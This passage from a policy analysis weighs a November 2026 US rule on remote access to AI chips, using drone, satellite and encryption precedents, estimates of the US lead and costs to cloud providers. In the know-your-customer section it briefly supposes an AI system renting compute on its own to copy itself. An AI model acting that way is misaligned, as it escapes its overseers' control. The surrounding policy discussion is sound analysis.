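But more American sales would not necessarily have reduced the harm. Horowitz and his co-authors expected the looser policy of 2020 to speed up the spread of drones overall, so the United States would have had to improve its customers' conduct enough to outweigh the extra drones. Schörnig (2017), in *Preserve Past Achievements!*, argued for keeping drones within the regime for the time being. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that loosening the rule for drones could make it easier to justify loosening it for missiles.

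### Commercial satellites

American law treated commercial satellites as weapons for most of the time after 1976. In 1996 the government moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter rules for civilian goods with military uses. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, then allegedly helped China work out why two of its rockets had failed while carrying American-built satellites. Officials feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. A law Congress passed in 1998 returned satellites to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) from 1999.

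*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) describes how the French company Alcatel Space, from 2002, advertised satellites without controlled American parts, which buyers could launch on Chinese rockets. Indonesia's Indosat ordered one to be launched on a Chinese rocket in 2009, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). Com Dev, a Canadian parts supplier, told the magazine that it had cut its American purchases because licences took too long.

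American companies noticed this at the time. In a US government survey published in 2014, 257 respondents said export rules had encouraged foreign companies to avoid American space products or design systems without them.

#### How much market share the United States lost

Estimates of the loss vary widely. The earliest came from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, and appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). Hoffner cites another from a 2007 study by the US Air Force and the Commerce Department. Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, reports the steepest fall, citing the Aerospace Industries Association.

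| Estimate | US share before | US share after |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite Industry Association | 75% (before the 1999 change) | 45% (late 2000) |
| Air Force and Commerce Department | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

The dollar estimates differ even more. In the 2007 study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to licensing problems from 2003 to 2006, or about $590 million a year. Members of the Aerospace Industries Association estimated their losses at $20.8 billion a year. Worldwide revenue from making satellites was less than $10 billion in 1999 (Via Satellite, 2000), so the association's figure must either cover much more than satellites or be badly inflated.

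Alcatel benefited the most. Its market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review, which also mentions an economic downturn in the same period.

#### Whether the rule caused the loss

Hoffner thinks the usual account puts too much of the blame on the rule. The American share fell most during the dot-com collapse, when the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation. Europe and China also had military and economic reasons to build up their own space industries.

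His most damaging point is that the industry's figures record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the customer orders it. If the trade group's first estimate used that method, most of the satellites it counted for 2000 were ordered before the rule. In that case, lost orders could explain little of that 30-point fall, although licensing delays might have held up some deliveries.

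The American share was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and peaked at 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. In 2011, the trade lobbyist William Reinsch had called the lost share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*. The share might have been even higher under looser rules, but the recovery is hard to reconcile with a lasting move to European suppliers.

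The European alternative also depended on American components more than its makers advertised. A State Department investigation found that the most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained controlled American parts. Some American suppliers had failed to get licences, and the government fined them. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's business, had abandoned the ITAR-free line.

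The government returned commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's rules in November 2014, but kept the ban on sales to China and the other countries in Group D:5, the list that the November 2026 chip rule also uses. The reform did not help customers who had wanted a satellite without American parts so that they could launch it from China.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra key bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker may have to try. Before 1996, the United States treated software with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition. Late that year it moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan for "key recovery" products, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Key recovery gives someone other than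 the user, potentially the police, a way to obtain the key.

A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but even 56-bit keys were becoming too weak. Foreign companies were already selling products with 128 bits or more. American law did not limit encryption inside the United States, so an American bank could use software that its German competitor could not buy from the same supplier.

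In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) looked for alternatives to American encryption products by searching the web, consulting trade publications and asking experts. They found 805 from 35 countries, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and they judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

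They counted products, however, so a program with ten users counted as much as one with ten million, and they had no figures for how many customers had switched. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. An official US study in 1996 had found that American software still dominated world markets, but that some customers chose foreign products over apparently weaker American ones.

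The clearest example of lost business was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. Banks outside the United States could get only weakly encrypted versions of the American browsers Netscape and Internet Explorer, and Brokat sold software that strengthened the encryption. It soon had half of Europe's internet banking market, according to a US government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues cite. By then encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue, so the American limit on one feature had helped it enter a much larger business.

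Brokat's customers could keep using their American browsers, however, because they replaced only the part that the rule had weakened. American companies also protected themselves by buying foreign encryption companies and leaving the engineers abroad, where they could export freely. Some of the apparent foreign competition was therefore American-owned.

Foreign encryption sellers used the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and no back doors, and Finland's Data Fellows said that its products fell outside the American rules. To the US government, these suppliers were less constrained because the police could not count on a recovery key, but many customers considered their products safer for that reason.

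In September 1999 the government announced much looser rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export strong encryption after a product review and had to report sales afterwards, while the government kept control over sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The George Washington University's page for its *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* (1999) says the survey "arguably" helped bring about the change. American companies had long argued that the old policy cost them sales and helped foreign rivals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, but the rapid growth of the internet was also creating new encryption companies. Without sales figures, nobody can separate the effect of the policy from the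 effect of the internet's growth.

### When customers moved, and how AI compute compares

Customers seem to have found it easier to leave American suppliers when foreign products were already good enough, came from more than one supplier, and needed few American parts, and when buyers did not mind losing the terms that came with American products. Advanced AI compute meets these conditions less fully than drones or encryption did.

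| Condition | Armed drones | Satellites | Encryption | AI compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate foreign product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Several suppliers | Yes, once Turkey entered | A few | Hundreds | No |
| Little need for American parts | Apparently | No | Yes | No for clouds abroad; partly for Chinese chips |
| Buyers indifferent to American conditions | Many | Some | Many | Chinese developers, yes; others vary |

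AI compute scores only "partly" on adequacy because Huawei's chips are still weaker for training. Huawei also dominates Chinese supply, so customers who cannot get its chips have few other Chinese sellers. Clouds in Malaysia or Thailand offer more choice, but the United States can regulate them, like the European satellites, because they use American components.

The table leaves out production capacity, which mattered less in the earlier cases. China could build 153 armed drones over five years without running short at home, and a software company can copy an encryption program at almost no cost. Huawei is short of AI chips, so production capacity limits displacement in AI in a way it did not for drones or encryption.

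Buyers' attitudes to American conditions are harder to assess. A government that wanted to use drones against its opponents faced fewer restrictions if it bought Chinese ones. A Thai company that rents chips to forecast sales gains little from a provider that asks fewer questions, unless the American checks delay its order or expose confidential information. Chinese developers have a stronger reason to leave American providers, since the November 2026 rule may exclude them altogether.

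Chinese open-weight models are much closer to the encryption case, because a business can run one on American chips, much as a German bank could add Brokat's software to an American browser. The encryption case therefore supports the view that controls on models displace more customers than controls on chips do.

Three cases cannot establish how often export controls backfire. All three are well known partly because American companies complained about them. A control that denied a product to its targets without sending buyers to other suppliers would have drawn fewer complaints and would be less likely to appear in a comparison like this one. For example, the missile regime's limits on drones have become a standard example of displacement, but the Congressional Research Service notes that many people regard the regime's standards as effective.

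The cases also cannot show which of the four conditions matters most. Drones and encryption met nearly all of them, so the comparison depends largely on satellites, which relied more on American parts and whose American makers recovered fastest. That faster recovery could have several causes, including the end of the telecommunications slump. The cases do show that restrictions can push even friendly governments towards less constrained suppliers, and that a large loss of market share can reverse within a decade. Estimating the chance of either outcome for AI compute would require a much larger sample of past controls, including ones that no industry complained about.

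## Do the security gains outweigh the cost to domestic providers?

The November 2026 rule probably adds a month or two to the American lead in AI capability, which is less than the published figures seem to imply. The cost to American companies is also smaller than their trade groups suggest, as long as other customers want the chips. Both estimates are rough, and people who accept them can still disagree about whether the gain justifies the cost.

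BIS says the rule should stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", as Holland & Knight quote it. Tan writes more concretely that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips in its work on automated targeting, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. A weapon that must react in real time needs its own chips, but a rented cluster is enough to analyse intelligence or train a leading model.

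Those uses need very different amounts of compute. A military institute could do useful analysis with a few hundred H100s, which is below the rule's threshold. The rule is better suited to slowing China's leading AI developers, who need thousands of chips at once. The main estimates of the rule's benefit measure only the delay to those developers, in months.

### ChinaTalk's estimate of six months

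ChinaTalk estimates that the rule gains the United States about six months, measured by how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of compute than they would have without it. The estimate covers only large clusters suited to frontier training, including rented ones.

The estimate's weakest assumption is the share of rented compute that the rule will stop, which explains about half the spread in the results. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. If that relationship is steady and the six-month delay is also measured at the end of 2028, the estimate implies that the rule stops a little over half of rented compute. A rule that stopped a quarter would add about three months of delay.

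As written, the rule covers nearly all the large rentals that outsiders can see, but BIS could approve many licences, and tenants could hide behind intermediaries. The exemption for recommender systems is another weakness, because the biggest tenant in Johor is probably ByteDance, which runs one of the world's largest such systems. Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist, told ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of the exemption would create a loophole "you can drive a Mack truck through". ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

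### How the Institute for Progress gets to 13 months

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the method and calls the evidence for the distillation estimate useful but scarce.

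Part of that evidence comes from DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The improvement was large, but DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see everything the model wrote. A developer that copies an American model through ordinary accounts sees less of what the model writes, and it is trying to build a leading model rather than a small one.

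Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This seems to support the institute's estimate that a 6.5-month gap remains after distillation, but it can't confirm the estimates behind that figure. The gap would also be 6.5 months if compute were worth eight months and distillation won back 1.5. The comparison may not be independent either, because Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the institute derived its 13 months from Epoch's capabilities index.

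Release dates also make the gap harder to measure. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

The ratio of 16 is open to challenge. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* put the number of chips at the end of 2025 at 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China, a ratio of only about three to one, though American chips are more powerful. It also argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because what matters is whether China can gather enough compute in one company to match the leading American developers. By that measure, if Beijing gave DeepSeek first claim on domestic chips, the rule could badly hurt Moonshot, which rents the chips it trains on, without holding China back much.

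### Months of compute and months of capability

ChinaTalk's six months is a delay in acquiring chips, so it isn't directly comparable to the institute's 13 months. ChinaTalk says the gap in what models can do is probably narrower than the gap in compute, and the institute's ratio gives a way to convert one into the other.

Suppose that each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds the same number of months to the lead. An advantage of 16 is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Rented chips make up about a third of the compute that China can use for frontier training. If the rule removed all of it, the American advantage would rise from 16 to 24:

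3.25 × log₂(24 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.9 months

If the rule removed half of the rented compute, the ratio would rise to 19.2 and the gain would be about 0.9 months. Distillation could reduce either figure further.

This calculation fits the simplest possible curve to a single estimate, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also leaves out the compute needed to run models. A Chinese developer that copied or stole an excellent model would still need chips to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI agents, and the rule's low threshold limits that too. Even so, anyone who reads ChinaTalk's estimate as six more months of American superiority is probably overestimating the gain several times over.

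Stopping distillation might extend the lead by more than the rule would. If the institute is right, ending distillation would add 6.5 months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. Even if only a third of the 6.5 months survived those workarounds, the gain would be slightly more than the rule could achieve by stopping every foreign rental.

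Those defences reduce revenue too, by perhaps 5 to 7 percent in Anthropic's case. An American provider can therefore lose customers by protecting its technology, even if the government doesn't restrict compute.

### What Nvidia and the American clouds lose

Nvidia's accounts show how much a sudden ban can cost, though the best figures concern the H20, its weaker chip for China. For the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments after the United States began requiring licences for the chip, and it was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. It forecast revenue of $45 billion for the next quarter and said the figure would have been about $8 billion higher without the restriction, which therefore cut expected revenue by about 15 percent.

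Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, more than in the previous quarter, even though it sold no H20s to customers in China. It sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere, a small fraction of the lost business, since few buyers want a deliberately weakened chip if they can get a better one.

The November rule should cost less for each chip it affects. Chinese companies abroad were mostly renting Nvidia's standard products, so a B300 that a data centre in Johor can no longer rent to a Chinese company is just as useful to an American or Japanese customer.

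American cloud companies do not publish what they earn from Chinese tenants, but some of those tenants are large. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other clouds (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*). Oracle's cancelled lease with Tencent, reportedly for five years, covered 100,000 chips. At $80,000 per chip, the price in Tencent's Japanese contract, the lease would have been worth $8 billion, or $1.6 billion a year. The terms may have been quite different, and Oracle loses that amount only if nobody else rents the capacity.

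Chinese tenants are a modest market for the cloud industry as a whole. SemiAnalysis had expected the biggest ones to lease nearly 4 gigawatts overseas by 2029. ChinaTalk compares that with the 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity expected in the United States by the end of 2026. The Chinese leases would equal about 7 percent of the US capacity, and many of them would be with non-American companies.

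### The New York Fed's study of American suppliers

The most careful evidence of commercial harm comes from a study by Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York first published in 2024. They tracked the business relationships, share prices, bank loans, profits and employment of American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. For share prices, they used abnormal returns, the gains or losses left after allowing for normal market movements.

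The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds* puts the average loss at $857 million, which implies roughly 150 companies. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. A follow-up by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns.

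American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including companies that the controls did not target. They also became less likely to take on new Chinese customers, because they feared that a lawful customer might pass technology to a restricted one. An untargeted company can therefore lose access when its supplier drops it, even if it would have preferred to stay.

The 2024 version found no sign that the suppliers had replaced Chinese customers with customers in the United States or friendly countries, and the later version, by Crosignani and Silva among others, says that they struggled to do so. This is direct evidence that lost Chinese customers are not easy to replace.

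The $130 billion fall in the suppliers' share value reflects lower expected earnings over many years rather than a yearly loss, so it includes sales that the suppliers had not yet lost and might never lose. It also leaves out any gains to other American companies, such as AI developers that faced weaker Chinese competitors. And because the study dates from 2024, it cannot show what happens when a rule frees up Nvidia's best chips during the buying rush of 2026.

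### Does lost revenue reduce research?

The chip industry argues that export controls do damage beyond one year's profits. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models the controls' effects and concludes that they reduce American chip makers' revenue, which means less money for research and fewer jobs. With less research, the next generation of American chips may lose some of the lead that the controls are meant to preserve. ITIF therefore wants controls kept to a minimum.

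Supporters of the controls reply that when chips are scarce, other customers will buy the ones China can't. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, Chinese customers want 20 and everyone else wants 110. Nvidia sells all 100 with or without the Chinese customers, so under a ban it loses nothing except perhaps some bargaining power over prices. If everyone else wants only 85, Nvidia loses 15 sales, which starts the chain of effects that ITIF describes.

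Most of the supply data for 2026 fit the shortage case. The United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's main companies. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad equal only about 5 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year.

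The US government evidently worries about shortages too. Under its January 2026 rule, exporters seeking a licence to sell H200-class chips to China must certify that the United States has enough supply (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

The spare capacity in Southeast Asia after the November rule counts against the claim that chips find other buyers, but it mainly concerns chips that operators had already installed. Nvidia can send next month's chips to Texas instead of Johor, but a Malaysian neocloud cannot easily move racks it has already wired up and is paying for with borrowed money. It has to find a new tenant nearby, perhaps at a lower price. The claim is therefore fairly convincing for Nvidia at present, but much less so for the data centres that bought its chips.

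The shortage may not last. If American companies cut their spending in 2028, Nvidia would want back the Chinese customers it had lost, but some of them might have rebuilt their software for Huawei's chips by then. ITIF's argument would then be much stronger than it is now.

#### Nvidia's customers and their competitors

Nvidia claims that wide sales tie foreign developers to American technology, but those sales also give the developers more compute. IFP argued in late 2025 that chips sold to China would add to China's total compute without replacing its own chip production. It estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China would, depending on the number format used to rate Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

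Any loyalty the chip sales create is also to a chip supplier, not to American model developers. ByteDance's spending on rented Nvidia chips counts as an American sale, but it may pay for a model that takes customers from OpenAI.

Anthropic emphasizes this point, calling the chip controls "incredibly successful" and saying that Chinese developers have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a clear interest in tighter controls, just as Nvidia has a clear interest in looser ones.

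Chinese competitors have so far taken little revenue from American AI developers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This comparison understates the pressure on American developers, because they can lose sales to free Chinese models without any Chinese company earning revenue. Nobody has measured how much of this competition depends on rented chips, so the benefit of restricting access for American developers is even harder to put in dollars than the loss to Nvidia.

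### Costs outside the company accounts

#### Intelligence

American agencies may be able to learn about Chinese AI work that runs on compute rented from American companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and Tan thinks Congress should weigh this before closing off access.

Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third-country clouds because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. Most of the large sites in Johor belong to non-American companies, and outside estimates of Chinese rentals differ so widely that the US government may know little more than the analysts do. The rule could even help the government learn more, since suppliers must now collect information about tenants, and Chinese developers who lose their leases in Malaysia might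 move to Virginia. If they move to Huawei's clouds instead, American agencies will probably learn less. The value of what the agencies learned before is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much this loss would matter.

#### Leverage

Critics of early action argue that the United States can cut off Chinese developers by surprise only once. If it had waited, it could have used the threat of a cutoff in a crisis or traded it for concessions. Chinese companies were renting more compute every month, so the threat of a cutoff was growing.

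But while the United States waited, Chinese developers would have trained models on those chips, and a later ban could not take the models back. Tan also notes that American leverage is already weakening as Beijing pushes companies towards domestic chips. The United States has lost the element of surprise, but a licensing rule is more flexible than a cutoff that works only once. BIS can approve some applications and refuse others, which gives Washington something to offer in negotiations. Closing the rental route may also make licences for physical chips more valuable to Beijing.

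#### Retaliation

China has shown that it can answer export controls with its own. In September 2025 the United States extended some restrictions to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms. On 9 October, in response to this and to American tariffs, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, according to Tan, and American defence companies depend on its magnets.

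Both governments then backed down for a year. The United States suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026, while China suspended its October controls and promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). Retaliation had forced the United States to suspend a security measure to regain access to these materials. The remote-access rule took effect ten days after the US suspension was due to end. If China responded to that rule in a similar way, the United States could lose more than the rental income, and the losses would fall on carmakers and weapons manufacturers that had no part in the rentals.

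#### Friction with host countries

The rule also requires other governments to accept American authority over data centres on their own soil. They lose revenue and some goodwill with China, and Tan expects resentment to be strongest in Southeast Asia. That resentment could hurt American hyperscalers, which are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Malaysia has cooperated so far, but a government that complies because it needs the chips may cooperate less when it has another source.

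### Which disagreements are about facts?

As a rough estimate, the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad would be worth about $42 billion over the life of the leases, at the rate in Tencent's Japanese contract. If the rule stopped all of these rentals, no other customer took the chips and the lead grew by 1.9 months, each added month would cost providers about $22 billion in revenue. If other customers took four fifths of the capacity, the cost per month would fall to about $4 billion. American companies would bear only part of either amount, because non-American companies own many of the data centres.

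The range of $4 billion to $22 billion reflects a factual dispute about how quickly operators find new tenants, which their 2027 accounts should largely settle. BIS's licensing decisions will show how much of the rented compute the rule stops. The gap between American and Chinese models may show how much that helped, if researchers can separate the rule's effect from that of the crackdown on distillation. China's response is also a factual question, but nobody can answer it in advance.

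Financial accounts cannot show how much a month of lead is worth. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", so $22 billion might seem cheap to him. Someone who expects China to build equally capable models soon afterwards, and to use them in much the same way, might think even $4 billion is too much.

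Some people want the extra months to stay as far ahead of China as possible, while others want American developers to have time to test their models without losing the lead. The rule is worth much less to the second group if developers use the extra time to go faster.

Nvidia's shareholders and Malaysian data centre owners carry much of the cost, while the benefits go to American model developers and, if the security case is right, to the American public. A government could accept this on the grounds that selling advanced chips to a rival is a privilege it may withdraw. A critic could agree with every estimate of the benefit and still object to making companies that broke no rules pay for everyone else's security.

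## Which forms of restriction displace the fewest customers?

A restriction displaces few customers if it applies to a small, clearly defined group and follows American chips to any data centre. The November 2026 rule follows the chips closely, but it also burdens many companies outside its target. The effect on those companies matters most for safety, because Chinese developers seem about as careful in one data centre as in another.

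In the earlier model, a narrower rule can lower total risk more than a broad one. With the same invented values (30 percent of lost compute replaced, at twice the risk), a broad rule that denies 100 units and drives away 30 bystander units lowers total risk by 10. A narrow rule that denies 60 units and drives away 5 bystander units lowers it by 19.

### Why rented compute allows finer control

In their comments to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that a government can control cloud access more precisely than chip sales. Once a chip leaves the country, the government cannot recall it and usually cannot tell who uses it or for what. Buyers can also combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider, by contrast, can keep checking a customer, limit its compute and cut off its access.

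They therefore advised against barring all Chinese customers from the cloud. They thought a ban would reduce American providers' market share, send demand to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own capacity. They preferred to deny large amounts of compute only to companies on the US Entity List. If a new generation of models turned out to be seriously dangerous, the government could quickly widen the restriction.

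This approach would displace very few customers, but switching off a customer does not undo the training that customer has already done. Heim and Egan expected the US government to learn of new dangers early, because a 2023 executive order required American developers to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. They also wrote before AI models could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. Someone who accepted their whole argument in 2023 could reasonably support a wider restriction now.

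### Checking customers instead of refusing them

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers verify the identity of every customer above a compute threshold, keep records and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would hire experts to run the scheme and would adjust the threshold as training became more efficient.

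The scheme would cover American as well as foreign customers, so the government would learn who was training the largest models. It would also require a real person or company behind each large account, which would make it harder for an AI system acting on its own to rent the compute it needed to copy itself.

Reporting requirements drive away very few customers. They also block very little access to compute, so they are mainly useful for giving governments the information to target later restrictions more narrowly.

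Industry usually objects to the cost. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that such checks cost financial companies in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. They reply that banks have to check every customer, while fewer than a dozen developers train models at the scale their scheme would cover. They also expected companies to object that providers already investigate customers before signing very large contracts. They answer that some companies do only what the law strictly requires, and that common reports would let the government compare providers. Microsoft's Brad Smith, however, had called for similar checks.

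### How much compute should trigger a rule?

The reply about cost depends on a high threshold, and the November rule's threshold is far lower than the one Heim and Egan had in mind.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Approximate equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 TPP for restricted companies | 758 H100s |
| AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders | 26,900,000 TPP a year | 1,700 H100s |
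| 2023 KYC proposal | 10²⁶ operations to train a model | 48,000 H100s for 60 days |

The last row assumes the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

A high threshold spares small customers, but it makes it easier for targeted customers to replace the compute they lose by renting smaller amounts from several providers. Heim and Egan suggested that providers compare lists of customers whose usage is close to the threshold, using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names they have in common. The Commerce Department would also collect regional totals every six months to spot a sudden rise in smaller rentals. Without that cooperation, a low threshold is the simpler way to keep the substitution rate down.

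The November threshold also harms unrestricted customers less than its size suggests, because it counts only compute that goes to restricted companies. A Thai hospital could rent 5,000 H100s without any of them counting toward the threshold. The burden on unrestricted customers comes from the proof required, since even a data centre with no restricted customers must show its chip supplier that it has checked. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites as key subjects for the industry's comments.

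Nvidia caps Chinese business at 49 percent of a cloud partner's services. The problem with capping a share instead of an amount is that larger operators can rent out more compute. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese developer, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months. An operator with 1,000 could rent the developer only 490, too few to be much use for training a leading model.

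### Ownership, location or use

A provider can check a customer's location more easily than its ownership. But a location test misses a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore, and could cut off a German engineer on a business trip to Shanghai. An ownership test stops companies from gaining access through such subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of customers wherever those customers operate.

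The list of restricted countries also affects how many customers are displaced. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November rule covers countries including Cambodia, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. None of these three has a leading AI developer. A Cambodian start-up would rarely need 758 H100s, but if BIS counts all restricted customers together, a provider might turn it away because Chinese tenants already use up the allowance. A shorter list would avoid this without giving Chinese developers any more compute.

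A test of intended use could exclude even fewer customers, because it would exclude only those doing dangerous work. Providers can ask customers what they plan to do, but Heim and Egan acknowledge that the answers are hard to verify, and that some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to check. The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to verify.

Applying the rule to middlemen should displace few of them. A Japanese software company that rents 1,000 H100s and sells the resulting model to a Chinese carmaker could avoid the rule by dropping the carmaker, and would then have no reason to leave its cloud provider.

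### American chips or American companies

A rule that applied only to American cloud companies would be easy to avoid, because a Chinese developer could rent the same Nvidia chips from a Malaysian company. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that American companies might also transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to avoid such rules.

The November rule avoids both problems by attaching the restriction to the chip. American export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers cannot use that exemption if they know the product will be put to a prohibited use. A cloud company that uses American chips therefore gains nothing from being foreign. This probably does more than any other feature to keep targeted customers from replacing the compute they lose. But an operator can still escape the rule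 by buying non-American chips, which will become a realistic option if Huawei ever has enough to sell.

Data centres inside the United States are the obvious gap, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that BIS will address it. Whether BIS should close the gap depends on the purpose of the rule. A government that wants to deny China compute has good reason to close it, but one worried mainly about less constrained providers might leave it open, because a Chinese developer that moved its computing from Johor to Virginia would come under closer American influence.

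#### The exemption for American buyers

American-owned operators in the five listed countries need no licence to buy chips, so a Malaysian company can still rent Nvidia chips from an American hyperscaler nearby. This exemption protects end customers but not Malaysian neoclouds, which have the strongest reason to consider other chips. Japanese and Australian operators in Singapore also have to wait for licences. Extending the exemption to companies from close allies, with the same monthly reports, would spare them the wait.

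#### Allied governments and the listed countries

If allied governments adopted the same rules, displaced customers would have fewer places to go. Heim and Egan suggested starting with Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. They thought the United States could force some countries to join by threatening to withhold chips, but that appealing to a shared purpose would work better.

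Agreement would take time even among willing governments. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* that allies would need wider legal powers, including over services, and more resources for export controls. They would also have to believe that such controls serve their own security, he said. Controls that apply to a chip wherever it goes let the United States act before allies agree, but give them less reason to see the rule as their own.

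The five listed countries can fairly object that their companies may suffer for their governments' shortcomings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that when BIS reviews a licence for one of these countries, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A Thai operator with perfect records can do nothing about either. The United States would reply that this gives the governments a reason to improve, and Malaysia has taken a step. Its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Power use is helpful to know because it gives a rough check on how many chips a site is running.

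### Licences with security conditions

A government can also approve a data centre on condition that it protects its chips and checks its customers. The conditions could extend to AI safety. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2023 that the United States sell its most advanced chips only to buyers who accepted minimum standards for AI. Most buyers would probably accept modest conditions as long as they couldn't get equally good chips elsewhere. But under stricter conditions, a customer who switched to a Chinese provider would escape more constraints, so relative risk would rise even if few customers left.

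The November rule moved away from this model by abolishing the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which had allowed BIS to approve a foreign data centre in advance. A general programme for validated end users remains, and the exception for certain companies in the United Arab Emirates, which Holland & Knight describe, also depends on advance approval. Without an advance approval designed for data centres, a neocloud with no Chinese tenants finds it harder to prove itself once and then buy freely.

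### What the Remote Access Security Act should cover

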